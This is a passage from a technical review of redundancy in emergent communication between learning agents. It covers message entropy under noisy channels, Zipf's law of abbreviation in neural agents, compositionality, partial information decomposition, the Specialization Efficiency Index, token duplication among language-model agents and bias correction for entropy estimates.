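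| Code | H(m), bits | Spare capacity | Synonyms | Repetition | Meaning not fully recovered | Bits that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4% | 2.88 |
| Fixed filler | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Random filler | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Split | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 2.4 |

"Bits that arrive" is the mutual information between the meaning and the message after erasure. Three of the codes have the same message entropy and the same spare capacity, yet their failure rates are 4%, 20% and 36%. Half of what the code with a random filler sends is noise, which gives it twice the entropy of the other three and makes it appear to use the full channel. All four codes have an excess length of one symbol, because one symbol would be enough if none were erased.

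The split code does better than its failure rate suggests, because if one symbol is lost, the other still narrows the eight meanings to two or four. The receiver is left with no information only 4% of the time.

The protection from the repeating code depends on the kind of damage. If the channel replaces symbols instead of erasing them, a receiver that gets 3 and 5 as the two copies of a symbol can tell that an error occurred but not which copy is correct. It would need a third copy to decide by majority.

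### Spare messages speed up learning

In *Understanding Redundancy in Discrete Multi-Agent Communication*, Thomas, Santos-Rodriguez and Piechocki (2022) varied the number of messages available in a referential game. Agents needed less experience to learn when they had more messages than the task required. But after training, these agents still tended to use several synonymous messages for each label in the dataset.

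A likely reason for the faster learning is that the receiver can't tell two meanings apart until the sender gives them different messages, and with a large message set this often happens by chance. If an untrained sender gave each of eight meanings a message at random, all eight would get different messages about 0.24% of the time with eight messages available, and 63% of the time with 64.

Spare capacity also helped agents in other experiments. Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents naming 1,000 inputs needed far more than 1,000 possible messages to succeed reliably. In *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021) normally gave their agents 25 possible messages for 16 meanings. Training became less stable when they cut the number of messages to 16.

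Thomas and colleagues suspected that the leftover synonyms would hurt performance on new data. To remove them without losing the faster start, they added an entropy term to the training objective and changed its weight linearly over time, so that it first rewards the sender for using many of the available messages and later penalises the sender for doing so. Agents trained this way learned about as fast, ended with much less redundancy and did better on new data.

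The better results on new data suggest that the synonyms in this game mostly didn't add useful detail, as the two symbols for two kinds of dog would. One plausible explanation for these results is that a receiver has to learn each synonym separately, so it gets half as many examples of each when a label has two.

### The most frequent inputs get the longest messages

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. George Kingsley Zipf attributed it to a wish to save effort. Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether the law also holds for messages between neural networks. A sender saw one of 1,000 inputs and wrote a message of up to 30 symbols, including the end marker, and a receiver had to name the input from the message. An input's frequency was proportional to 1/rank, so the most common one appeared 13% of the time, a thousand times as often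 as the rarest.

The agents did the opposite of what Zipf's law predicts. Nearly all messages were close to the maximum length, and the most frequent inputs got the longest ones. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average lengths, weighted by how often each input or word occurs, were as follows:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.29 |
| English, 1,000 most frequent words | 3.68 |
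| Trained agents, with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Trained agents, no penalty | 29.40 |

Random typing means hitting the 40 keys at random until the end marker comes up, and discarding any message already taken. The trained agents' messages were even longer than the ones this produces. Chaabouni and colleagues also reassigned the agents' messages to inputs at random 100,000 times. The actual average length was significantly above the shuffled averages, so chance did not explain which inputs got the longest messages. Messages were also very long when all inputs were equally common.

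Message entropy does not reflect this difference in length. The input distribution has an entropy of about 7.5 bits. Chaabouni and colleagues kept only runs with more than 99% accuracy, so almost every input had its own message, and the message entropy must have been close to 7.5 bits whether the average length was 29.40 or 7.22 symbols. The channel could carry about 153 bits per message.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the bias toward long messages to the receivers by testing networks before training. Untrained senders did not favor long messages and behaved like the random typist. The researchers then fed several codes to untrained receivers and measured how far apart the messages were in the networks' internal states. The trained agents' long messages were the furthest apart and so the easiest to distinguish, while human words were hard to distinguish. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning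 and communication pressures in neural networks*, add that long messages leave more room for differences, because n symbols from an alphabet of k allow kⁿ combinations. Long messages therefore help the receiver, and the sender faces no penalty for their length.

Chaabouni and colleagues shortened the messages by adding a penalty, α times the message length, to the quantity that training minimises. With α = 0.5 the average length fell from 29.40 to 7.22 symbols and frequent inputs got shorter messages, as in human languages, though the code was still about five symbols longer than the ideal. The penalty also slowed training and reduced the number of successful runs. With an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, α = 1 brought the messages close to the shortest possible code, but with any larger α the agents failed to learn to communicate. Galke and Raviv describe later work by Rita and colleagues that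 restored Zipf's law with a penalty on long messages and an "impatient" receiver, which tries to guess the meaning as early in the message as it can.

Ueda and Washio (2021), in *On the Relationship between Zipf’s Law of Abbreviation and Interfering Noise*, found that messages may be long partly because of the training method. The sender usually gets a bonus for spreading out its choices, which makes the end marker less likely at the position where the sender should stop. Messages became shorter when Ueda and Washio reduced the bonus for later positions, but more frequent inputs still tended to get longer messages (the rank correlation between frequency and length was 0.33).

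Ueda and Washio then added random noise to the sender's internal memory during training. The correlation fell towards zero as the noise increased and was 0.008 at the highest level. They suggest that the noise builds up as the sender writes, which makes it hard to produce long messages consistently. This would favour shorter messages without an explicit penalty for length, but the noise only removed the reversed pattern and didn't produce Zipf's law.

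The long messages are also repetitive. Chaabouni and colleagues found that in more than 97.5% of runs, the code's ten most common symbols occurred twice in a row more often than their frequencies alone would predict. Human words did not show this pattern, and the repetition increased with the maximum message length.

Penalties can remove repetition directly. *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023) adds terms to the training objective that penalize message complexity and mutual information between a message's symbols. In a traffic junction task, these terms cut message size in bits by a factor of 2.3. Agents trained without them did worse, but agents needed more experience to learn when the penalties were heavier.

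### Training with masked symbols

Repetition could not help any of these agents once they had learned the task, because their channels delivered every symbol intact. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gave agents a reason to repeat themselves. The term "implicit repair" comes from the study of conversation and means phrasing something to prevent a misunderstanding rather than clear it up afterwards.

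The sender saw a photograph and described it with ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. During training, the receiver had to find the photograph among up to 1,024 candidates. In the noisy version, the channel replaced each symbol with an "unknown" marker with a fixed probability. The sender learned only whether the receiver chose correctly, not which symbols were lost. The messages had plenty of room for redundancy, since ten symbols can carry about 43 bits and a separate message for each of roughly a million photographs would take only 20 bits.

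On a clean channel with 1,024 candidates, agents trained with noise and agents trained without it both reached 99% accuracy. When the channel masked half the symbols on average, agents trained at that noise level still reached 82%, while agents trained without noise reached 11%. With 4,096 candidates, the accuracies under the same masking were 68% and 6%. Vital and colleagues also masked exact numbers of symbols. Agents trained with noise had around 75% accuracy after losing five of the ten symbols, about the same as agents trained without noise had after losing one.

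The noise training that protected agents also lowered their accuracy on clean tests when the training game was too easy. Among agents trained with only 16 candidates, those trained with noise scored 55% on a clean test with 1,024 candidates, while those trained without it scored 67%. The gap disappeared when agents trained with 1,024 candidates.

Vital and colleagues conclude that noise makes agents build redundancy into their messages. Their results fit that conclusion, but they inferred the redundancy from accuracy and did not measure it in the messages. The receivers trained on a clean channel had never seen the "unknown" marker, so they might have failed even if the surviving symbols contained enough information, which could explain at least part of the gap. Training a fresh receiver on masked messages from each sender would separate the two explanations.

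Ueda and Washio replaced one symbol of a message with each of the other possible symbols in turn and counted how often the receiver then gave the wrong answer. They treated a symbol as redundant if replacing it rarely caused errors. Agents that trained while the channel replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of symbols had more redundant symbols at the beginning, middle and end of their messages. This measure has a similar limitation, because it doesn't distinguish a symbol whose information is repeated elsewhere in the message from a filler that the receiver ignores.

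### Noise without more redundancy

Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025), in *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, measured the messages themselves. The sender saw either a list of 594 yes-or-no attributes of a concept or a picture of a coloured shape, and the receiver chose among five candidates. The sender had a vocabulary of ten symbols and could end a message before its maximum length, which was set between two and five symbols. They compared two kinds of noise, at error rates from 0 to 30%, and averaged results over 20 trained models per setting. An erasure channel replaces a lost symbol with a special one. A deletion channel removes the symbol and closes the gap, so the receiver doesn't know that a symbol is missing or where it was.

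They expected noise to make messages more redundant. Their measure was relative redundancy,

$$R(m) = 1 - \frac{H(m)}{H_{\max}(m)},$$

where H_max is the highest entropy that messages with the same distribution of lengths could have. It is spare capacity as a share of the maximum. In most settings, the redundancy of the messages the sender produced fell as noise increased. Switching off a small charge for length made little difference. Only with the deletion channel and attribute lists did senders respond to noise by writing longer messages, which came close to the maximum length.

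Their agents coped better with damaged messages after training on a noisy channel, much like those of Vital and colleagues. Klamra and colleagues therefore doubt that redundancy explains this and suggest that compositionality, or some other feature, does. A code is compositional if its parts stand for parts of the meaning, as "red" and "hat" do in "red hat". Compositionality is usually measured by topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two meanings are and how different their messages are. Moderate noise raised topographic similarity on the erasure channel when senders saw attribute lists, and on the deletion channel when they saw pictures. In the other two combinations, the effect was faint or unclear.

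This is good evidence against a general rule that noise increases redundancy, but it doesn't fully show what happened inside the messages. In the example with eight meanings, the repeating, fixed-filler and split codes all have a relative redundancy of 50%, so a sender could replace an unused position with a repeated symbol and gain protection without changing R. Klamra and colleagues also let the sender choose symbols at random during testing, which allowed them to compute entropies directly from the probabilities. Any random variation in the messages raises H(m) and so lowers R. Reporting repetition and H(m|x) separately would show whether either of these happened.

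The two experiments also differ in how much information a message could carry. Five symbols from a vocabulary of ten can carry at most about 17 bits, compared with 43 for the agents of Vital and colleagues. Senders with the smaller limit may have had little capacity left for redundant copies.

### Why a compositional code suffers less from noise

Kuciński and colleagues proved a result that explains why noise might favour compositional codes even without redundancy. Suppose each object has K features, each with the same number of possible values. Each object has its own message, made of K symbols from an alphabet of that same size. The channel replaces each symbol, with some probability, by a different one chosen at random, and the agents' loss grows with the number of features the receiver gets wrong. Then, unless the noise is strong enough to destroy the message entirely, the codes with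 the lowest expected loss are exactly the compositional ones.

For example, a compositional code for two shapes and two colours might use aa for a red square, ba for a red circle, ab for a green square and bb for a green circle. The first letter gives the shape and the second gives the colour. Swapping the messages of the two circles makes the red circle bb and the green circle ba. If noise turns the first letter of aa into b, the receiver of the compositional code concludes "red circle" and gets one feature wrong. With the swapped code, it concludes "green circle" and gets both wrong. If each letter changes independently with probability 0.1, the expected number of wrong features is 0.20 for the compositional code and 0.28 for the swapped one.

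Both codes have a message entropy of 2 bits, with no spare capacity, synonyms or repetition. Both deliver a damaged message 19% of the time. Compositionality makes each error smaller, which helps only if a partly correct answer is useful. Unlike repetition, it doesn't make errors rarer.

The experimental results were less clear-cut than the theorem. Kuciński and colleagues had agents describe pictures that varied across four shapes and four colours, using two symbols from an alphabet of five, and ran 100 random starts for each noise level. Average topographic similarity was 0.79 without noise, peaked at 0.87 with a noise level of 0.1, and then declined. Accuracy fell as noise increased. With 64 possible messages instead of 25, noise levels up to 0.08 did not improve topographic similarity, which peaked at a noise level of 0.24.

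In the theorem, the number of possible messages equals the number of meanings, so the sender has no spare capacity for repetition. Kuciński and colleagues acknowledge that in a more general setting noise could favour error-correcting codes that aren't compositional. The training objective also scored shape and colour separately, which rewards partly correct answers. When the researchers scrambled the labels, so that each "feature" was an arbitrary mixture of shape and colour, the agents' codes became compositional with respect to the scrambled features.

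### When redundancy is worth its cost

On a reliable channel, repetition and excess length are waste once the agents have learned the task, but they may be useful during learning. Long, repetitive messages are easier for an untrained receiver to tell apart, and a large message set makes it easier to find a working code. This would explain why fewer of Chaabouni and colleagues' runs succeeded with a length penalty, whereas Thomas and colleagues kept early learning fast by allowing redundancy at first and penalising it later. It seems better to remove redundancy late than to forbid it from the beginning.

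On a channel that loses symbols, repetition protects a message if the copies aren't all lost together and the receiver has learned to use whichever one survives. In the example with eight meanings, adding a second symbol cuts failures from 20% to 4% but doubles the length of every message. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the error rate and on how much harm a failure does, neither of which H(m) measures. Choosing synonyms at random takes up as much of the channel as a second copy would, but gives the receiver no protection.

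Redundancy also doesn't help if the task gets harder after training. Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, trained agents on images with one object or digit and tested them on images with two. They also trained agents with random candidates and tested them with candidates from the same class as the target. Accuracy fell in both cases. A message that means "dog" is enough when the other candidates are cars, but if they are dogs of other breeds, even sending "dog" twice doesn't identify the target. Detail that was irrelevant during training would help, but the measures in the previous section count it as excess.

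Samiei and colleagues instead let the sender adjust its messages at test time. Before sending a message, the sender reads its draft with a copy of the message-reading network it developed while playing against itself, and changes its message generator until the draft picks out the target. This improved accuracy on the harder tests, sometimes with longer messages. However, the receiver may read a message differently than the sender does when the inputs are unfamiliar.

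The entropy H(m) can't distinguish waste from protection because its formula includes neither the symbols inside a message nor the channel. The information about the meaning that survives the channel, I(x; received message), is much closer to what matters. It is 2.88 bits for the repeating code and 2.4 for the other three. But this average doesn't distinguish the fixed-filler code, which loses everything 20% of the time, from the split code, which loses something 36% of the time but everything only 4% of the time. Choosing between those two requires knowing their accuracy at the error rates the agents will actually face.

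## Redundancy between the messages of several agents

Whole messages can repeat each other, just as symbols within one message can. Suppose the four-object game has two senders that both see the object, and one receiver that has to name the colour. If both senders use the colour code, each message has an entropy of 1 bit, the task minimum, so neither could be more compact. But their entropies add up to 2 bits, and the receiver learns no more from both messages than from one.

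The mutual information between the two messages, I(M₁;M₂), is 1 bit here, which shows that they overlap. But it also counts shared information that is irrelevant to the task. If both senders use the whole-object code, their messages share 2 bits, and one of those is about shape, which the receiver doesn't need. A better measure has to take into account what the receiver needs to know.

### Shared information minus synergy

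Let T be what the task requires the receiver to know, and M₁ and M₂ the messages of two agents. The usual measure is

$$I(T;M_1) + I(T;M_2) - I(T;M_1,M_2).$$

The last term is what the receiver learns about T from both messages together. If the messages overlap, adding up what each contributes counts the overlap twice, and subtracting the last term reveals it. Information theorists call the result co-information.

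It doesn't measure overlap alone, though. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information in two sources into four parts. Shared information R is available from either message alone. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from only one of them. Synergy S is available only from the two together. The three measurable quantities are then sums of these parts:

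$$I(T;M_1) = R + U_1,$$
$$I(T;M_2) = R + U_2,$$
$$I(T;M_1,M_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the last gives R − S, the shared information minus the synergy. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) also notes this.

In the following four cases, a, b and c are independent coin tosses, each carrying 1 bit of information. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

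| Case | The receiver needs | Agent 1 sends | Agent 2 sends | I(T;M₁) | I(T;M₂) | I(T;M₁,M₂) | R − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bit | a | a | a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | b ⊕ c | b | c | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Separate bits | a and b | a | b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | a and b ⊕ c | a and b | a and c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When both agents send the same bit, their messages share 1 bit. In the exclusive-or case, a receiver needs to know whether two switches are in the same position, and each agent sees only one switch. Knowing one switch's position leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, so each message alone gives 0 bits about the answer, but the two together give 1. Scoring the messages one at a time and dropping those that score 0 would remove both. Side information can combine with a message in the same way, as in the Guess Number code that added the visible digits to the hidden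 ones.

Co-information is zero in both of the last two cases. When the agents send separate bits, their messages have no redundancy. In the mixed case, both agents send a, which adds one bit of redundancy, and the exclusive-or adds one bit of synergy that cancels it. Williams and Beer objected that co-information can't distinguish a team with no redundancy from a team whose redundancy and synergy are equal.

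Shared information can be useful. Suppose two agents each name a colour correctly 90% of the time and make their errors independently. Each message carries 0.53 bits about the colour and the pair carries 0.74, so R − S is 0.32 bits. The second message still adds 0.21 bits, because the receiver can be more confident when the two agree.

Overlap also protects against lost messages, just as repetition within a message protects against lost symbols. In the exclusive-or case, losing either message leaves the receiver with no information about the result. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a general tradeoff: redundancy makes a system robust, while synergy lets the same number of parts carry more information but makes the system vulnerable to the failure of any one of them.

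### Why the split is disputed

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced, aims to split R − S into its two terms. The three equations have four unknown parts, so someone has to define one part, usually R.

Williams and Beer defined R outcome by outcome. For each possible value t of T, they work out how much each message reduces, on average, the surprise of learning that value. They take the smaller of the two amounts and average over all values:

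$$R = \sum_t p(t)\,\min_i I(T{=}t;M_i).$$

This gives a strange answer for separate bits. Suppose agent 1 names the colour, agent 2 names the shape, and the receiver needs both. For every object, each message reduces the surprise by 1 bit, so the smaller amount is always 1 and the formula gives 1 bit of shared information, even though the messages have nothing in common. The equations then make the synergy 1 bit too, as in the mixed case. The original definition therefore can't distinguish an efficient team from a wasteful one.

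*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued early on that the definition doesn't capture redundancy properly, and proposed a replacement that works for two sources. A popular simpler definition, the smaller of I(T;M₁) and I(T;M₂), also gives 1 bit here, so it doesn't help. Riedl and Rosas note that this simpler definition is standard for variables with a bell-shaped distribution and can serve as an upper bound on redundancy for other variables.

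One fix is to require that the shared information equal I(M₁;M₂) when T is just the pair of messages, so that independent bits share nothing. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that this requirement, called the identity property, conflicts with Williams and Beer's axioms for three or more sources if no part of the decomposition may be negative.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved a more basic conflict that doesn't rely on the identity property. They started from three features of ordinary information theory:

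- Information is never negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- Information about two facts equals the information about one of them plus the information about the other once the first is known (the chain rule).

No decomposition into shared, unique and synergistic parts can keep all three. Two agents that send independent bits are enough to show this, if the receiver needs to know agent 1's bit and whether the two bits agree.

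Suppose two agents each send an independent, fair random bit, and the receiver learns agent 1's bit and whether the two bits agree. The total redundancy between the messages depends on which of these facts is counted first. If agent 1's bit is first, the messages share nothing about it, because agent 2's message carries no information about it. Once the receiver knows that bit, agent 1's message adds nothing about the agreement, so the total is 0 bits. If the agreement is first, the messages share nothing about it, because neither message alone carries information about it. But once the receiver knows whether the bits agree, either message alone determines agent 1's bit, so the messages share 1 bit and the total is 1 bit.

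Researchers have responded by giving up different properties. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Larger teams make the decomposition harder, since three agents give 18 parts and only 7 equations, and five agents give 7,579 parts and 31 equations. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit at five sources, so researchers often decompose pairs or triplets and average the results, which misses information that only a larger group carries jointly.

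None of this affects R − S, which needs only ordinary mutual information. But a reported amount of shared information or synergy means little unless the definition of redundancy is stated with it.

### The Specialization Efficiency Index

Estimating any of these quantities for real-valued vectors is hard, and some researchers measure the similarity of the vectors instead. Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the Specialization Efficiency Index (SEI):

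$$\text{SEI} = \frac{\text{mean cosine similarity between agents' messages}}{\text{success rate}}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Zhang and colleagues average this similarity over all pairs of agents and all rounds of communication. They interpret a low average as a sign that agents succeed while specialising in different kinds of message.

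They computed the index for five existing algorithms in the simulated road junction, with five agents and one round of communication. CommNet averages the agents' vectors, and IC3Net adds a gate that lets each agent decide when to communicate. TarMAC and GA-Comm use attention, which weights messages by their relevance to the receiver, and MAGIC learns who should send to whom. Multiplying each index by the success rate that Zhang and colleagues report for the same setting gives the approximate similarity.

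| Algorithm | SEI | Success rate | Similarity implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC3Net | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| CommNet | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| GA-Comm | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| MAGIC | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| TarMAC | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

IC3Net scores better than CommNet, and MAGIC better than TarMAC, because their success rates are higher. Within each pair, agents' messages are about as similar to one another under one algorithm as under the other. If CommNet's success rate rose to 100% and its messages stayed as similar as before, its index would fall from 0.6 to 0.43, which would look like specialisation.

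Using cosine similarity to measure overlap is a bigger problem than dividing by success. Suppose two agents both see which of four objects is present. Agent 1 sends a one-hot vector with its 1 in the object's position, and agent 2 sends the same vector shifted one place, wrapping from the last position to the first. For object 2, the messages are (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The 1s never line up, so the cosine and the index are always 0. But each message completely determines the other. If the receiver needs to identify the object, each message carries 2 bits and the pair also carries 2 bits, so the messages share all their information and the receiver needs only one of them.

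If agent 2 instead sent the negative of agent 1's vector, the cosine would be −1 and the index would be negative, an even better score for messages with identical content. The index can also overstate redundancy. If each agent sends a vector whose first component is always 10 and whose second is +1 or −1, decided by its own independent coin toss, the average cosine is about 0.99, although the messages share no information.

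It is also unclear which vectors the index compares. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the similarity between messages from different agents, but the formula uses their symbol for the combined message that each agent has after aggregation. The two readings would give very different results in a system like CommNet, where each agent receives the average of the other agents' messages. If five agents sent mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between any two messages would be 0, but the cosine between any two averages would be 0.75 because they share three of their four vectors.

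These weaknesses matter more in training than in evaluation. Zhang and colleagues also add the index to the training loss, together with IEI, a companion index of entropy per success. Agents could lower this loss by pointing their vectors in different directions without sending different information.

### Redundancy in the receiver's combined message

A receiving agent usually combines all incoming messages into one vector, or embedding, before it acts. In *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) found that different components of this embedding carried overlapping information, even in a system whose senders already filtered out unnecessary messages.

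They also set random components of the embeddings to zero in two existing systems and found that some of the reduced embeddings worked better than the full ones. They concluded that some components harm decisions. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because each result came from only a few test episodes, and among many random masks some would beat the full embeddings by luck.

Their method, Dimensional Rational Multi-Agent Communication (DRMAC), makes two changes. The first is a redundancy penalty. A copy of the receiver's encoder, with random noise added to its parameters, processes the same messages and produces a slightly different embedding. After a further small network has transformed both embeddings, the method computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ between component i of one and component j of the other over a batch of examples. The penalty is

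$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j\ne i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum pushes each component to stay the same despite the noise, and the second pushes different components to be uncorrelated. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

DRMAC also uses a small network to compute a mask from the agent's own observation. The mask multiplies each component of the embedding by a number between 0 and 1, so the agent can give less weight to components that don't help its current decision. The method trains the mask only on task reward, measured after a trial update of the other networks.

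Sun and colleagues tested DRMAC on two versions of Hallway, in which agents on separate tracks must reach a goal at the same time, and on six simulated StarCraft II battles. It did better than four communication methods and one method without communication on almost all eight tasks. On one battle map, removing either the penalty or the mask lowered performance. Adding DRMAC to three existing communication methods (MASIA, SMS and TarMAC) improved all three.

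These results support the claim that reorganising the receiver's embedding helps agents learn, but they don't show that the agents communicate more economically. Every agent in the basic version still broadcasts its full message at every step, so the method saves no bandwidth. If two agents send the same bit, the encoder can store it in one component, and the penalty won't detect the repetition. The penalty also detects only correlation. For example, a component that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it determines the square.

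### Synergy in groups of language models

Language-model agents write to each other in ordinary language rather than in codes they invent, but researchers have begun to apply the same measures to them. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used partial information decomposition on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents saw neither each other's guesses nor the size of the group, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They exchanged no messages, so the results concern redundancy and synergy between their guesses.

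Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the plain condition, agents had only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation and personality. In the third, agents had personas and were told to think about what the others might do. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions.

For every pair of agents, Riedl measured how well their current guesses predicted their next guesses and used Williams and Beer's definition to split that information into parts. Synergy was higher than in shuffled data in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups would succeed, but their interaction did (0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs both a shared goal and complementary roles. This is plausible, but it rests on one task and a modest effect, and Riedl acknowledges that the link to performance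 is hard to establish because synergy and redundancy develop alongside performance.

The choice of definition matters a lot here because the target is the pair of next guesses, as in the separate-bits case. Two agents that ignored each other and repeated their own previous guess, high or low, would score 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The simpler definition that Riedl used as a check would give the same result. The raw amount of synergy is therefore not evidence of coordination, and the conclusion depends on the comparison with shuffled data. One of Riedl's shuffles shifts the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks the coordination between them.

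A second test, of whether the group's error predicted its own future better than the individual guesses did, gave mixed evidence. About 3.5% of groups passed the usual 0.05 threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but a test that pooled all the groups was highly significant.

### Repeated text between language-model agents

Studies of language-model agents that exchange messages mostly measure redundancy by counting repeated text. *AgentTaxo* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) identifies duplicated tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, as a major overhead in such systems and calls it a "communication tax". One agent's reasoning often goes to other agents again for checking. *Token Coherence* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which 86% of tokens were duplicates when agents had a flat arrangement and 72% when they worked in a chain. Sending one planning document of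 8,192 tokens to five agents at each of fifty steps would use about 2 million tokens.

*Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports lower figures for a narrower kind of waste. Five-agent code review systems used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and 29–38% of those tokens were context sent to agents that didn't act on it.

These percentages aren't comparable with R − S, which concerns several messages to one receiver. Much of the duplicated text is instead the same document sent to several receivers, each of which may need its own copy. Counting identical tokens also misses facts that two agents state in different words.

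Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured redundancy as the mean cosine similarity between embeddings of the agents' outputs, which is closer to SEI. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Similarity by itself had no detectable effect on performance (a coefficient of 0.006, p = 0.78). Its effect became slightly more positive as team size grew (0.024, p = 0.034), but this was one of nine interactions tested, so the evidence is weak.

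*AgentDropout* (2025) defines redundancy by its effect instead of measuring message content. Communication is redundant if the team does at least as well after some of the links between agents are removed. This is close to what a designer wants to know, but the definition applies to sets of links, so testing links one by one can mislead. If two agents send a receiver the same bit, either link can be removed without loss, but if both are removed, the receiver has to guess the bit.

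## Estimating entropy from samples and from real-valued vectors

In the toy games, a researcher can compute the message probabilities p(m) exactly by showing the trained sender every possible input once and recording its messages. This takes four trials in the game with four objects, and Guess Number, with 256 inputs, is hardly more work.

In most multi-agent tasks, researchers can't calculate the entropy of messages exactly. A robot's position can take infinitely many values, and its message may also depend on everything it remembers. Researchers have to run the agents, record their messages, and estimate the probabilities from the record. Even this fails for real-valued vectors, because two messages are almost never exactly equal.

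### Why counting misleads

The obvious method, the plug-in estimate, uses the observed frequencies in the formulas as if they were the true probabilities. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) computes the mutual information between one agent's messages and the other's actions from a table of how often each pair occurred in test games. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri explain in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015), a guide for neuroscientists, that plug-in entropy is too low on average, while plug-in mutual information is typically too high.

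Two tosses of a fair coin show the first error. Half the time both tosses land the same way and the estimated entropy is 0; otherwise it is 1 bit. The estimate averages 0.5 bits, but the true entropy is 1 bit. If two unrelated fair coins are tossed together twice, both land differently on the second toss one time in four. Each coin then seems to predict the other perfectly, and the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. In all other cases it is 0, so the estimate averages 0.25 bits when the true value is 0.

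The errors shrink as the sample grows. For r inputs, s messages and N samples, Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average error of the information estimate to a first approximation. In bits, it is

$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N\ln 2},$$

and the entropy estimate falls short by about (s − 1)/(2N ln 2). Suppose a sender has 16 inputs and 16 messages and chooses its message at random, ignoring the input. After 1,000 samples, the average estimate is still

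$$\frac{15\times 15}{2\times 1000\times 0.693} \approx 0.16 \text{ bits}.$$

That is small next to the 4 bits such a channel can carry, but an agent just beginning to communicate may well convey no more than that. The error also grows with the size of the vocabulary, so a comparison between a small channel and a large one favours the large one even if neither carries any information. Ince and colleagues warn neuroscientists about the same problem, that a finer description of a neuron's response will appear to carry more information simply because it has more possible values.

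The plug-in estimate of entropy also can't exceed log₂ N for N recorded messages, a limit it reaches when they all differ. A sender with a separate message for each of a million photographs has a message entropy of about 20 bits, but the estimate from 1,000 samples would be about 10.

### Corrections, and where they go wrong

The correction that takes the least computation is to subtract the expected error. In Bâ's simulations with independent variables, this brought the average estimate close to zero. But the formula for the expected error assumes that every input can occur with every message, which is not true for successful agents.

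When a deterministic sender gives each of 16 equally likely inputs its own message, the true information is 4 bits. Each input has only one possible message, so no spurious variety inflates the estimate. The more careful formula from Ince and colleagues counts only the messages that can occur with each input, and it gives an error of −0.01 bits here. Subtracting 0.16 bits anyway would make a nearly perfect estimate worse.

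Shuffling estimates the error from the data. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* shuffled the labels to remove any real link, computed the information, repeated this 100 times, and subtracted the average from the unshuffled value. It counted a neuron as informative only if its unshuffled value exceeded the largest of the 100 shuffled ones. The same steps work for messages and inputs. For the deterministic sender, though, shuffling is wrong in the same way as the simple formula, because shuffled data resemble the random sender's data, not the deterministic sender's.

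*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) uses a related measure, adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 to 1. This makes codes with different numbers of messages easier to compare.

Extrapolation avoids assuming anything about the code. The researcher computes the estimate on all the data, on halves and on quarters, fits a curve in 1/N, where N is the number of samples, and reads off the value for an infinite sample. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* found that synergy estimates tended to remain too high after extrapolation and too low after shuffling, so the two roughly bracket the true value. Both methods worked well once N exceeded 4 × S × R², where S is the number of states and R is the number of values each of two sources can take. For two agents with 16 messages each and 16 states to describe,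 that means more than 16,384 samples. Few studies of synergy between agents mention such a threshold.

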